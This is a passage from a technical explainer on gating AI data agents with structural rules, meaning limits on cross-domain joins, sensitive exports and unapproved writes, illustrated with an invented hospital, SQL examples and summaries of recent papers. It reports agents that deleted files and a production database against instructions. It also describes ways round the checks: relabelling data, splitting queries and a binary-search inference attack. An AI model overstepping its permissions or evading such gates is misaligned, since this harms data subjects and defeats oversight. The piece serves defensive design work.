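# Structural data-governance rules for AI agents: blocking cross-domain joins, sensitive exports and unapproved writes

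## What data agents do and the three rules they are held to

A data agent is an AI model that plans and runs queries, code and tool calls on an organisation's data. Given a question in ordinary language or a task such as correcting last month's invoices, it works out which data it needs, writes code to fetch or change them, and returns the result. Organisations already have rules for this kind of work, mostly written for human staff. Some limit a quantity, such as the number of rows a query may return. Structural rules instead depend on which data an operation combines, where it sends them, or whether somebody approved it. For example, a hospital's rule against linking diagnoses to bills applies regardless of how many patients are involved.

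An organisation can enforce such a rule by putting a gate between the agent and the data. A gate is a program outside the agent's control that receives each operation the agent proposes and allows it, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

### From a request to a result

Most business data sit in tables. A table has named columns, and each row is one record, such as an invoice. The schema lists the tables with their columns and data types. SQL is the usual language for querying the tables.

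*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how the agent works. A large part of the work is finding the right table. OpenAI's data platform held 70,000 datasets in January 2026, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* puts the number at 90,000 by May. The agent reads column names and types, records of which tables feed which others, staff notes about tables, and past queries, which show what people usually join. Then it writes SQL, runs it and checks the results. If the result is empty because of a wrong join or filter, it changes the query and tries again. It can then publish a notebook or a report.

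The person who asked the question may see little of this. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, notes that a simple question-to-SQL tool issues one query, which the user could read, while a more autonomous agent picks the sources to join, retrieves more than it returns and builds its answer over several steps. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a study of enterprises in six industries, describes data scattered across many database systems with conflicting duplicates, so answering a question takes more than good SQL.

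Structural rules mostly concern joins, writes and exports. A join links rows from two tables by a value they share. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A suppliers table has a row with the key b1 and the brand Nike, and a products table has a row for a red shirt with the supplier key b1. The join matches the two rows on b1. If the query selects only the product's name, the output is "Red shirt". The brand doesn't appear, but the output row exists only because both input rows did. An output row's provenance is the record of which input rows produced it and how the query combined them.

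A write changes stored data or their structure. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the move from reading to writing as the central difficulty with the new agents. A tax agent that only reads the accounts can at worst give a wrong estimate, but one that also reconciles them and files the return can overwrite earlier filings and submit a legally binding document.

An export sends data, or something derived from them, to a sink outside the place where those data are governed. A sink is anywhere data can go. Ang and colleagues list tables, files, model prompts, tools, agent memory and outside services. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent that sends records to a hosted service for processing has disclosed them to that service, regardless of where the finished report goes.

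### A hospital group and its rules

Suppose a hospital group gives its managers a data agent that can access four tables and two buckets (named storage areas for files in a cloud service).

| Place | Contents | Domain or status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical.Diagnoses(patient_id, code) | one row per diagnosis | Clinical |
| Billing.Invoices(patient_id, amount, status) | one row per invoice | Billing |
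| HR.Staff(staff_id, salary) | one row per employee | HR |
| Consents(patient_id) | patients who agreed to the linking of their diagnoses and bills | reference list |
| Report bucket | the group's internal reports | approved for Clinical data |
| Partner's bucket | files shared with an outside company | not approved for Clinical data |

A domain is a group of tables with one owner and one purpose, and here it is the first part of each table's name. The right-hand column holds labels, which are machine-readable marks for the domain, sensitivity or permitted use of a table, column or sink. A gate needs these labels because the owner of a value such as the number 250 or the code F32 can't be determined from the value itself.

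The group has three rules:

1. **The join rule.** No query may link Clinical data with Billing data for a patient who is not in Consents.
2. **The export rule.** No Clinical data, and nothing derived from them, may go to the partner's bucket.
3. **The write rule.** Nobody may change Billing.Invoices without a recorded approval of that change.

The group is invented, but its join rule follows an example in *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026), in which a hospital administrator lets a physician read customer profiles or health records but forbids combining them by customer ID without consent. A similar rule in finance lets an analyst see advisory data and trading data but not combine them.

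Take two patients. Patient 101 has the diagnosis code E11, type 2 diabetes, and a paid invoice for 400. Patient 102 has F32, a depressive episode, and an unpaid invoice for 250. Only patient 101 is in Consents. A manager asks which diagnoses leave the most money unpaid, and the agent writes this query:

```
SELECT d.code, SUM(i.amount) AS unpaid
FROM Clinical.Diagnoses AS d
JOIN Billing.Invoices AS i ON d.patient_id = i.patient_id
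WHERE i.status = 'unpaid'
GROUP BY d.code
```

The database matches diagnoses to unpaid invoices by patient, then adds up the amounts for each diagnosis code. It returns a single row: F32, 250. This correctly answers the manager's question, but producing it broke the join rule because the query linked patient 102's diagnosis to a debt without consent. Summers and Wu summarize this problem as "correctness is not safety", and better SQL would not have prevented it.

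If the agent then saved the row to the partner's bucket, it would break the export rule too, because the code came from a Clinical table. If it marked the debt as waived on its own initiative, it would break the write rule.

### The gap that access control leaves

Access control decides which accounts may read or change which data. The manager's account may read Clinical.Diagnoses to count cases and Billing.Invoices to chase debts. When the query arrives, the database checks the account's permission for each table separately, finds both, and runs the join. The hospital could block the join by withdrawing one permission, but the manager could then no longer do one of these tasks, and no rule forbids either.

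*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) distinguishes access policies from data-flow rules by what they can refer to. An access policy refers to the schema, for example to a particular account and table. A data-flow rule can also refer to properties of the query, such as which tables it combines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a similar distinction and uses "action control" for limits on what a system may infer, which tools it may call and what it may do with the data it can reach.

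This gap existed before AI agents, but agents make it matter more. OpenAI's agent has what Xu and colleagues call strictly pass-through access, so users can query only the tables they may already read. That is sound access control, but it doesn't restrict how those tables are combined. *Data Governance in the World of Agents* (Mangtani, Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) lists as a risk that an agent acting as a user's proxy "inherits everything the user can see". A human analyst with the same permissions would probably hesitate before matching psychiatric diagnoses to debts. An agent that revises its query until rows come back can't be relied on to hesitate, and where several agents share one database account, the database can't identify whose request it is serving. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST,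 lists among its open questions how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated them, and whether the user may see the combined response.

The hospital could extend access control by building a view (a stored query that people read as if it were a table) that contains only the consented pairs. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a system that generates such views across a whole warehouse and ties each access to a declared purpose. Views work for uses that somebody foresaw, but the account must also lose its direct access to the two underlying tables, because an agent that can read both can write the join itself.

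Exports have the same problem. The agent's account may need permission to write to the partner's bucket because the group sends the partner other files, and that permission applies whatever a file contains. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that involves no attacker, in which Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered messages in an inbox. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see them. The agent is allowed to read both messages, so a helpful reply to Marco could include the figures. Microsoft's remedy is to label each message with its permitted readers and allow the reply to go only to people on both lists. Priya's message is labeled for Alex and Priya, and Marco's for Alex and Marco, so only Alex can receive the reply, and the agent cannot send it to Marco unless a person decides to allow it.

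An agent can have permission to make a write that nobody has approved. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a permission, which is a policy entry allowing a specific operation, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer. The agent needs permission to update Billing.Invoices to make even an approved correction, but it has that permission whether or not anyone has approved a change.

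Databases also have integrity constraints, conditions that every stored row must meet. DAPLab's *Data Flow Control* (2026), from a research lab at Columbia University, illustrates their limits with a tax agent that reads a table of receipts and fills a table of expenses. US law lets a filer deduct only half the cost of a business meal. An access rule cannot hide the meal receipts, because the agent has to consider every receipt. A constraint on the expenses table cannot enforce the 50% limit either, because the receipts table is where meals are identified. In the hospital, a constraint might require an invoice's status to be "unpaid", "paid" or "waived", but it would accept an unapproved waiver because "waived" is an allowed value. Constraints also cannot block the forbidden join, because they check only stored rows and the join stores none.

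### Before, during and after

A check can run before, during or after a query. Its timing determines what information it can use and what it can still prevent.

Before the query runs, the gate has the query, the labels and, for an export, the destination. It can refuse the manager's query because the query joins Clinical and Billing without referring to Consents. It can also detect that a file with a Clinical label is about to go to the partner, or look up whether an approval exists for a change to an invoice. A refusal at this point leaves nothing to undo, which is one reason *Environment Steering*, by Summers and colleagues, checks an agent's tool calls before they execute. The gate doesn't have the rows, so if the query refers to Consents indirectly, its text may not be enough to determine whether patient 102 is in the result.

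In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) tested such early checks on a small scale. Two agents received the same 21 questions about synthetic data, with the same interpretation of each question. The agent that translated each question into a query and ran it directly committed seven policy violations. The other, which had a policy gate and several validation steps before execution, committed none. Both were right on 90% of the questions they chose to answer, so the difference in violations came from the checks rather than better queries. The study shows that the arrangement can work, but it used 21 invented questions and a policy written out in full, so it doesn't establish the violation rate a real hospital could expect.

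While the query runs, a check can examine its rows before anything leaves the database. The check can find that patient 102 is not in Consents, then either drop that patient's contribution and release the rest or stop the whole query. Data flow control, which Summers and Wu present in their paper of that name, works at this stage by testing each output row against the input rows that produced it. For writes, a database can keep changes provisional inside a transaction and discard them if a check fails. Meta has applied the idea to a whole working environment. Mangtani and colleagues describe a closed container in which the software explores data broadly while the agent stays outside and never receives raw data. Results leave through one exit, where the check covers the data that actually went into the output. These methods work only while the effect can still be reversed, and a transaction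 cannot recall an e-mail that has been sent or a file that a partner has downloaded.

Logs and audits come after the fact. An auditor with good provenance records could establish exactly which diagnoses the manager's query linked to which debts, but only after the manager had read the answer. Writes can do more damage, and do it faster. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports on a coding agent whose user had told it to leave the original files alone. The agent followed folder links from a test copy back to the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. It then told the user honestly what it had done, but this was little help in recovering the files because the deletion had also destroyed the stored history from which the user could have rebuilt them. DAPLab mentions a similar case at the software company Replit, whose agent deleted a production database despite an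 instruction not to. Audits are still worth having because they can catch mislabelled data. A gate that works from labels will let through a table of diagnoses that somebody labelled as Billing, and a later review of the logs may be the first chance to notice.

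## Why no limit on rows or bytes can express these rules

No volume limit, however strict, can replace the hospital's three rules. A volume limit caps something a program can count, such as rows returned, rows changed or bytes scanned. An organisation might hope to use one instead because it needs no labels, which take work to write and keep correct, and because systems that run an agent's queries often have such limits already.

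### The limits in use

The simplest limit is a fixed cap on each query. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests data agents on a simulated food delivery company whose 941 GB warehouse has 235 tables and 7.49 billion rows. Each query may scan at most 20 GiB and save at most 1,000,000 rows, and a run ends after 500 model turns. The number of queries has no limit, so about 44 queries at the cap could scan as many bytes as the whole warehouse holds. The agents can also ban customers, freeze payouts and correct couriers' pay through a separate interface, where the scan cap doesn't apply.

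A gate can refuse a query that would produce too many rows before it starts, because the database can estimate the number in advance. The planner, the component that decides how to execute a query, estimates how many rows each step will produce. *CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026) describes a gate that compares this estimate with a threshold. The gate handles queries in Cypher, a language for databases that store records and the relationships between them. In one example, an agent requests actors and movies without saying how they are related, so the database would pair every actor with every movie. The planner estimates 2.4 million rows and the threshold is 100,000, so the gate refuses the query and suggests adding a relationship between the two.

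The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the type of query. Tomczak compared them with actual row counts for 300 queries. The median forecast was exactly right, 56.3% were within a factor of two, and 77.3% were within a factor of ten. But the median forecast was 39 times too high for queries that filter on a property, and more than a million times too high for paths of unlimited length. A gate that relies on such forecasts will block some harmless queries, which is the safer mistake when the aim is to protect the database from overload. The gate's whole series of checks took a median of 5.6 milliseconds, so speed is not a problem.

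*BAP-SQL* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows the forecast to the agent as well. The agent has a joint budget for the text it can hold at once, the number of queries, the size of the results and the database's work. At the tightest of four levels, it gets one query, 80 tokens of results (a token is a word or part of a word) and 250,000 steps of database work. At the loosest, it gets eight queries, 2,500 tokens and 4 million steps. Before running a query, the agent can request a forecast and then rewrite the query. The forecast combines the query plan, statistics about the tables and a trial run that returns zero rows. Whatever the forecast, a separate program enforces the caps during execution.

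At the two tightest budget levels, the trained agent answered 3.4 and 3.6 percentage points more questions correctly within budget than the same model trained only on worked examples. It also used 4.5% and 5.0% fewer tokens, but it did not reduce the database's work. At the loosest level, an agent with the same tools but trained only for correct answers did 1.4 points better than the trained agent.

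Volume limits stop a runaway query before it ties up a shared database, keep costs predictable, and restrict how much a single mistake can expose or destroy. A cap of 100 deletions would have saved most of the 48,000 files that the coding agent in TechRadar's story deleted. Such a cap works without any knowledge of what the data mean, so an administrator can conveniently apply the same one to invoices, diagnoses and salaries. The hospital's rules, however, depend on the differences between these kinds of data.

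### Equal counts, opposite verdicts

Let *p* be an operation that an agent proposes, and let *v(p)* be the list of its counts:

*v(p)* = (rows read, rows returned, rows changed, bytes scanned, bytes sent, estimated cost)

A volume limit is a function *f* that takes this list and returns "allow" or "refuse". It could be a single threshold, a weighted sum of several counts, or a model trained to recognise unusual numbers. A rule *R* also assigns "allow" or "refuse" to each operation. Now suppose that two operations *p* and *q* have the same counts, but the rule allows one and forbids the other:

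*v(p)* = *v(q)*, but *R(p)* ≠ *R(q)*

Then *f(v(p))* = *f(v(q))*, because *f* receives the same input both times. The limit therefore either blocks the permitted operation or allows the forbidden one. This holds for every *f*, so tuning the limit can't fix it. A volume limit can reproduce a rule only if the rule treats all operations with the same counts alike, and one such pair is enough to show that it doesn't.

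For the join rule, suppose the hospital's billing department also keeps a table called Billing.Reminders(patient_id, code), which gives the reason for each payment reminder. Patient 101 has the code R10 and patient 102 has R20. The manager asks which reasons leave the most money unpaid:

```
SELECT r.code, SUM(i.amount) AS unpaid
FROM Billing.Reminders AS r
JOIN Billing.Invoices AS i ON r.patient_id = i.patient_id
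WHERE i.status = 'unpaid'
GROUP BY r.code
```

The database reads two reminders and two invoices, finds one match among the unpaid invoices and returns one row (R20, 250). The query about diagnoses also read two diagnoses and two invoices, found one match and returned one row (F32, 250). If the hospital stores the two code tables in the same way, both queries have the same row counts, byte counts and cost forecasts. The reminder join is allowed because it stays inside Billing, but the diagnosis join breaks the join rule.

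If patient 102 signs the consent form on Tuesday, the manager's query about diagnoses breaks the join rule on Monday, but the same SQL complies with it on Wednesday. The query never reads the Consents table, so its row and byte counts are the same on both days.

Under the export rule, for example, the agent may save a file of 5,000 diagnosis codes to the report bucket but not to the partner's bucket. The file has the same rows and bytes in both cases.

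For the write rule, take this statement:

```
UPDATE Billing.Invoices
SET status = 'waived'
WHERE patient_id = 102
```

A write that changes one row is lawful only if it has a recorded approval, but the statement and its effect on the table are the same with or without one.

Adding more counts to *v* doesn't fix the volume limit. An administrator could also measure the number of tables, the number of distinct values or the running time, and each pair would still match because both operations handle the same amount of data. Session totals would match too if the agent had done the same lawful work before *p* as before *q*. In the export and write examples, even a gate that read every byte of the file or the statement couldn't tell the two cases apart without knowing the sink or looking up the approval.

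### Where to set the threshold

A cap of *T* rows allows a query if it returns *T* rows or fewer. The hospital's finance office runs a lawful monthly report of 200,000 invoices, so *T* must be at least 200,000 to allow it. The manager's forbidden query returns one row, so *T* must be zero to refuse it, but a cap of zero would also block the report and every other query that returns any rows.

A compromise cap of 10,000 rows is worse, because it blocks the lawful report and still admits the forbidden join. It also gives the agent a reason to fetch the report in 20 pieces, which a per-query cap like the one in Argo-Bench would permit. A byte cap works no better, because "F32,250" is seven characters long and any useful cap would admit that. Refusing small results fails too, because the lawful query about reminders also returns a single row.

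Resource limits can even steer an agent towards a forbidden operation. CYGNET advised adding a relationship between the actors and movies, and the repaired query passed. In the hospital, the same advice would replace an unmatched pairing of diagnoses and invoices with a join on patient_id. That join uses far fewer resources, but the join rule forbids it for patients who haven't consented. Peng and colleagues similarly found that tight limits favour one compact total over a long list of rows. When a rewrite turned failure into success at the tightest level, the median result shrank from 121 tokens to 46. The manager's query about diagnoses already returns such a total. Neither system was designed to enforce data-governance rules, and a small result or low resource use is not evidence that a query is lawful.

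Volume still has some value as a warning sign. If an agent suddenly reads fifty times its usual amount, somebody should look into it. Checking for such spikes can catch bulk theft, but it won't catch the export of one patient's diagnosis.

### When a number conceals a label

A cap that names the domains, such as "at most zero rows may link Clinical with Billing", would block the join, but it no longer depends on size alone. The gate has to check which domain each table belongs to and whether the query links them, and a limit of zero rows is then just a ban on that link.

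If every table in the hospital's data doubled in size, an ordinary cap might start refusing a query it used to allow, but the zero cap's verdict would not change. If somebody relabelled Billing.Reminders as Clinical, every quantity would stay the same, but the zero cap's verdict on the query about reminders would change.

Counting the rows read from each domain would not be enough either. Consider a report that shows the number of diagnoses next to the total unpaid amount:

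```
SELECT (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Clinical.Diagnoses) AS diagnoses,
       (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM Billing.Invoices
        WHERE status = 'unpaid') AS unpaid
```

Like the forbidden query, this query reads two rows from Clinical and two from Billing and returns one row. But it complies with the join rule because it doesn't match any patient's diagnosis to that patient's bill. To tell the two queries apart, the gate would have to count only the rows that a cross-domain join produces and leave out patients who have consented, which means applying the join rule itself. Likewise, enforcing a cap of zero Clinical bytes to the partner's bucket, or of zero unapproved changes to invoices, means applying the export or write rule itself.

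A minimum group size is a harder case because it does use a number to protect people. An organisation might require every output row to summarise at least ten patients. Counting rows can't show whether an output meets this requirement, since a total for one patient and a total for a million patients are both one row. To apply the requirement, a gate needs the provenance of each output row and a label marking the column that identifies a person.

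A minimum group size of ten is also a different rule from the hospital's. It makes it harder to single somebody out, but it doesn't check whether patients agreed to the linking. It would allow a total for 50 depressed patients who never consented and block a total for one patient who did.

Some rules combine labels with quantities. For example, US restrictions on sending bulk sensitive personal data to certain countries set different thresholds for different kinds of data. A gate can't apply them using only the number of people whose data is being sent, because it also needs the kind of data and the destination.

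### What structural rules leave unlimited

Conversely, a rule that depends only on the domain, the sink and the approvals cannot express a row limit. Suppose an agent runs two queries on Billing.Invoices and sends both results to the report bucket. One returns 10 rows and the other 200,000. The domain, sink and approvals are the same for both, so such a rule must allow both or block both. A cap of 10,000 rows would allow only the first.

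An agent that copies every diagnosis in the hospital into the report bucket breaks none of the three rules, even if the manager needed only a count. An approval to "waive small debts" might cover three invoices or 30,000, depending on how the agent interprets "small". To limit such mistakes, the hospital also needs a volume limit alongside its structural rules, and the gate should allow an operation only if it passes both.

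### Counting distinct facts across a task

Simple counters are also a poor measure of how much an agent has obtained. *FactGate* (Minmin Wu, 2026) points out that a count of queries ignores the size of the answers, a count of rows treats a total over millions of records as a single row, and a count of bytes depends on how the software encodes the data. In one of the paper's examples, the same small grouped query counts as 1 query, 5 rows, 79 bytes, 15 weighted cells or 36 provenance facts. If the agent repeats the query, the simple counters go up again, although the agent has obtained nothing new.

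FactGate is a gateway in front of a PostgreSQL database that holds fixed snapshots of an organisation's reporting data. A person approves a task, and the approval comes with three budgets, which the task shares with any subtasks that the agent delegates:

- **Result facts** are the distinct values that the queries select for release.
- **Dependency facts** are the distinct stored rows and cells that those results rest on, under FactGate's rules for each kind of operation.
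- **Outcome facts** are the distinct conditions that the queries test, plus one for each distinct combination of a query and its answer.

Each fact has an identity, such as "the amount in row 2", so FactGate can keep a set of facts instead of a running count. A fact already in the set doesn't count against the budgets again. For a new query, FactGate runs the SQL, works out which facts are new, and checks all three budgets in a single transaction before it can release the result.

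Wu illustrates this with a five-row table whose columns are id, dept and amt. Three rows have the department code S. The budgets are 6 result facts, 12 dependency facts and 7 outcome facts.

| Request | New result facts | New dependency facts | New outcome facts | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| id and amt for department S | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 2 |
| The same rows in two queries, one for id and one for amt | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 4 |
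| A page with two of the three rows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 / 12 / 5 |
| The first query with the condition amt > 5 added | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| An exact repeat of an earlier query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 / 12 / 7 |
| Rows for department T | refused | refused | refused | 6 / 12 / 7 |

The first query returns three rows with two cells each, which makes six result facts. Each row's result depends on the row itself, the dept cell that the condition tested and the two visible cells, which makes twelve dependency facts across the three rows. The two outcome facts are the condition on dept and the query with its answer. Splitting the query or paging through its rows releases no new data, so it adds only outcome facts. The request for department T needs new facts, but the budgets are already full, so FactGate refuses it and adds nothing to the totals.

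Wu tested the budgets on a fixed sequence of 100 queries that looked up receipts, paged through them, rephrased conditions and repeated totals. Each budget allowed about 70% of the distinct facts the full sequence would reach. Row-level security, a database feature that restricts an account to certain rows, answered all 100 queries. FactGate answered 36, refused the 37th and released nothing afterwards.

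A follow-up experiment gave ordinary row and query counters the same 70% allowance, 175 rows or 70 queries, and ran the sequence in three different orders. In every order, the queries that the counters allowed drew on all 18 dependency facts, while FactGate stopped at 12. The counters failed because 84 of the 100 queries add no new fact, so a counter can refuse 30 queries and still let every fact through. The test used a ten-row table and derived its budgets from the same sequence that it then ran, so it shows how the two methods differ but gives little guidance on what budget a hospital should choose.

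This precision slows queries: a new query through FactGate took 21.8 to 144.0 times as long as the same query sent directly to PostgreSQL, with medians from 85 milliseconds to 3.8 seconds. The delay depends more on the number of facts involved than on the number of rows returned. One query that returned three rows depended on 1.2 million facts and took 2.46 seconds, compared with 30 milliseconds when sent directly. Most of the time for such large queries is spent working out the facts. Checking them against a history of about a million facts and recording the result took a median of only 163 milliseconds. Wu concludes that delays of several seconds suit batch jobs rather than interactive agents. FactGate also accepts only a restricted form of SQL, which covered 55% of 40 test queries that a language model wrote.

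Even exact budgets limit only what the gateway releases, and an agent can infer more than that. In another of Wu's experiments, a program searched for a hidden maximum between 0 and 2,047 by asking how many values exceeded a threshold and halving the range each time. Each question used two outcome facts, so a budget of 12 allowed six questions, which narrowed the value to 32 possibilities. A budget of 24 allowed the eleven questions needed to find the exact value, 1,910. Wu then simulated eight budget sizes. The smallest that admitted all 23 queries in a legitimate reporting task was also the smallest that let the attack succeed. This experiment covered only one task and one hidden number, but it suggests that an organisation may not find a budget that permits all the useful work and also keeps such a value secret.

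FactGate's budgets are still volume limits, because the gateway identifies each fact but the budget check uses only the number of new facts. At the start of a task, the hospital's two joins would add the same numbers of facts, so any budget that admits the lawful query about reminders also admits the forbidden query about diagnoses. Wu presents FactGate as a complement to data flow control, which determines whether a flow is allowed, while FactGate determines whether the next allowed flow fits the task's remaining budget.

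Wu also replayed the 100 queries through Passant, the open-source software that implements data flow control, with a rule that limited results to one department. Passant checks each query separately and keeps no running total, so it could not stop the sequence once the agent had obtained a certain amount of data. Of the 66 queries that return rows, 56 returned the expected rows. The other ten returned empty pages because Passant split the results into pages before applying the rule. All 34 counting queries failed because the database rejected the SQL that Passant had rewritten. Wu did not test the two systems together.

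## Labelling the data and reading a query before it runs

A structural rule refers to domains, sinks and approvals, but an agent's SQL identifies data only by table and column names. Before the query runs, the gate therefore has to work out which stored data those names stand for, look up the data's labels, and follow the labels through the query to its result. This is a static check, meaning it examines the code without executing it.

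### From SQL text to a verdict

The check takes six steps:

1. A parser turns the SQL text into a tree. The tables are its leaves, each filter, join or grouping is a node above the data it works on, and the top node produces the result.
2. The gate replaces every name with what it stands for. An alias such as `d` becomes Clinical.Diagnoses, a view becomes the query that defines it, `*` becomes the full list of columns, and a subquery becomes a branch of the tree.
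3. It fetches each table's labels from the catalogue, the organisation's register of tables, columns, owners and labels.
4. It passes the labels up the tree and combines them wherever branches meet.
5. It compares the outcome and the sink with the rules.
6. It allows the query, refuses it, or holds it for approval.

In pseudocode:

```
check(sql, sink):
    tree = resolve(parse(sql))
    labels, links, changed = profile(top node of tree)
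    if a rule forbids (labels, links, changed, sink): return REFUSE
    if a rule requires an approval that is missing:   return HOLD
    return ALLOW

profile(node), by kind of node:
    table    its labels from the catalogue; no links
    filter   the profile below it, plus a link between
             any two columns that it compares
    join     both profiles below it, plus links from the join condition
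    union    both profiles below it
    select   the profile below it
    group    the profile below it
    write    the profile below it, plus the table it changes
    other    REFUSE

A parse error, an unresolved name or a missing label also returns REFUSE.
```

A table that a statement writes to is also a sink. If a statement waived the bills of every patient with the code F32, the status column in Billing.Invoices would reveal diagnoses. The gate can catch this because the statement carries the Clinical label.

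Suppose the partner runs a payment-support scheme for patients with depression, and a manager asks the agent to send it their unpaid bills. The hospital has a view called OpenBills, which selects patient_id and amount from the unpaid rows of Billing.Invoices. The agent writes this query and names the partner's bucket as the sink:

```
SELECT b.patient_id, b.amount
FROM OpenBills AS b
JOIN Clinical.Diagnoses AS d ON b.patient_id = d.patient_id
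WHERE d.code = 'F32'
```

| Node, from the leaves up | Labels | Links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing.Invoices, found inside OpenBills | Billing | none |
| Filter: status = 'unpaid' | Billing | none |
| Clinical.Diagnoses | Clinical | none |
| Join on patient_id | Billing, Clinical | Invoices.patient_id with Diagnoses.patient_id |
| Filter: code = 'F32' | Billing, Clinical | the same |
| Select patient_id and amount | Billing, Clinical | the same |

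The gate refuses the query under the export rule because the result has a Clinical label and the partner's bucket isn't approved for Clinical data. The query also breaks the join rule because it links a Clinical column to a Billing column and Consents isn't in the tree. Even if it were, the gate might still need the rows to determine whether the query used Consents properly. Checks during execution, such as DAPLab's data flow control, handle that case.

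The output would have been one row, with patient 102 in one column and 250 in the other, both from Billing. A gate that checked only the output columns would have let it through. But the filter kept only patients with depression, so anyone who knows what the file is for would learn that patient 102 has depression.

### Why the labels never drop out

The algorithm simplifies a method that De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues devised in *An Authorization Model for Multi-Provider Queries* (2017) for queries that several organisations and cloud providers carry out together. Leaving encryption aside, they describe each intermediate result by the columns it shows, the columns used earlier to filter or group the data, and the groups of columns that the query compared with each other. Someone may receive the result only if they have permission for all three. The policy is closed, so anything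 not explicitly authorised is forbidden.

In their example, a query over a hospital's and an insurer's data finds the average insurance premium for each treatment given to stroke patients, and keeps averages above $100. The result shows only treatments and premiums, but its description also includes the disease column used in the filter and the link between the hospital's social security numbers and the insurer's customer numbers. De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues prove that, as a query plan proceeds, a column can move between the three parts of the description but can't leave it. The proof assumes that the plan discards unneeded columns at the start. The method is deliberately coarse and treats the conditions B = 10 and B > 10 alike, although the first reveals more about B.

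Their rule for counts is too lenient for the hospital, though, because it keeps only the columns that the query groups by. A plain count of Clinical.Diagnoses would have an empty description, but the hospital's export rule covers anything derived from Clinical data. The algorithm above therefore keeps the labels of every table the query reads. Even a total for the whole hospital group has a Clinical label, so the partner can receive it only if the hospital writes a rule that permits such totals.

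The join rule depends on the links instead. The earlier report that put the number of diagnoses next to the total unpaid amount has both labels but no links, so the gate allows it under that rule.

### Resolving the names

Much of the difficulty is in reading the query. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) gives an example from an online shop where one view selects every column of a second view that is defined later in the log. An older tool, SQLLineage, recorded a single entry for "all columns" instead of the four actual columns. It also attributed four columns to the second view that don't belong there. LineageX, which uses the open-source SQL parser sqlglot, sets the first view aside, works out the second, and then returns to the first. When connected to a PostgreSQL database, it can instead get the query plan from the database, which has already resolved the names.

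LineageX also separates columns that supply output values from columns that appear only in conditions. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which columns a change would affect, it found those that supply values but missed those in conditions. The same error would have missed both Clinical columns in the query about depressed patients' bills, because they appear only in conditions. The comparison was a single demonstration on an old model, but fixed rules can identify these columns, so a gate doesn't need a language model for this step.

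A check on the tree need not block much legitimate work. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built one for an agent that answers business questions. Before a query runs, the check allows only reads and rejects unknown tables, retired columns and joins that the company's definitions forbid. A second check examines the results. Together they rejected none of 140 queries that Lee knew to be correct. Lee designed them to prevent wrong answers rather than to keep domains apart, so the result does not measure how many forbidden joins such a check would miss.

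### Who assigns the labels, and how they go wrong

The owner of a table usually knows its domain, but an organisation also needs to stop people from inventing labels or changing them without authority. Microsoft's *Governed tags* describes labels that only authorised users can assign, with values from a fixed list. The agent's account should not have permission to assign labels, because an agent that could relabel Clinical.Diagnoses as Billing could get past any rule that relies on them.

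Labelling by hand is slow in a warehouse with tens of thousands of tables. Databricks' *Governed tags* describes a classifier that finds sensitive columns with AI and regular expressions (patterns for matching text). This suits e-mail addresses, which have a recognisable form, but a code like F32 is harder to classify because it could be a diagnosis, a room or a product.

Labels can also pass from a container to its contents, but how far they pass depends on the platform. According to Snowflake's *Tag inheritance*, a tag on a table also applies to its columns. Databricks' *Apply tags to Unity Catalog securable objects* says that, for access policies, a tag on a group of tables applies to each table but not to the columns. A gate that looked up only column labels would therefore find the Clinical label in Snowflake but miss it in Databricks.

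Agents create new tables all the time, and those tables need labels too. Snowflake's *May 14, 2025 — Data Governance release notes* (2025) announced general availability of a feature that copies tags from a table to anything built from it. According to Snowflake's *Automatic tag propagation with user-defined tags*, if a source's tag changes, the tag on any view of it changes too. A copy receives the tags that apply when the data is moved, but not later changes.

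Three kinds of error can follow:

- **A label is missing.** As Databricks explains, a policy based on tags starts to protect new data once the right tags are in place. If the gate treated an unlabelled table as unrestricted, an agent could save diagnoses in a new table and export them before anybody labelled it. Under deny by default, the gate refuses any query on the table until it has a label. Harmless tables then need an explicit label such as "unrestricted", so that the gate can distinguish them from tables that nobody has reviewed.
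- **A label is stale.** Suppose an agent copies Billing.Reminders on Monday. On Tuesday the hospital discovers that some reminder codes reveal psychiatric treatment, and it adds a Clinical label to the original. The copy still has only its Billing label, so the gate would let it go to the partner. To fix this, the hospital needs a record of where each copy came from and a job that updates the copies' labels.
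- **A label is wrong.** In Snowflake, a tag that somebody sets by hand takes precedence over one that the system would copy from the source. A table derived from diagnoses therefore remains "Billing" if a person once marked it so. Deny by default doesn't help, because the table does have a label.

Joins complicate inheritance further because a Snowflake tag has only one value per table, so a table derived from both Clinical and Billing can't have both values in a single "domain" tag. By default, Snowflake sets the tag to CONFLICT, which a gate can treat as unclassified. An administrator can instead have Snowflake keep whichever value comes first in a list. That works for levels of secrecy, where "confidential" should override "public", but it would silently discard one of the two domains. Using a separate tag for each domain avoids the problem.

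More checks don't correct a bad label if they all use the same catalogue. Lee notes that the agent's two checks share one set of definitions, so both can miss a mistake in those definitions.

### What the parser misses

Even with perfect labels, a parser works only from the text it receives. Consider this query:

```
SELECT patient_id, risk_score(patient_id)
FROM Billing.Invoices
```

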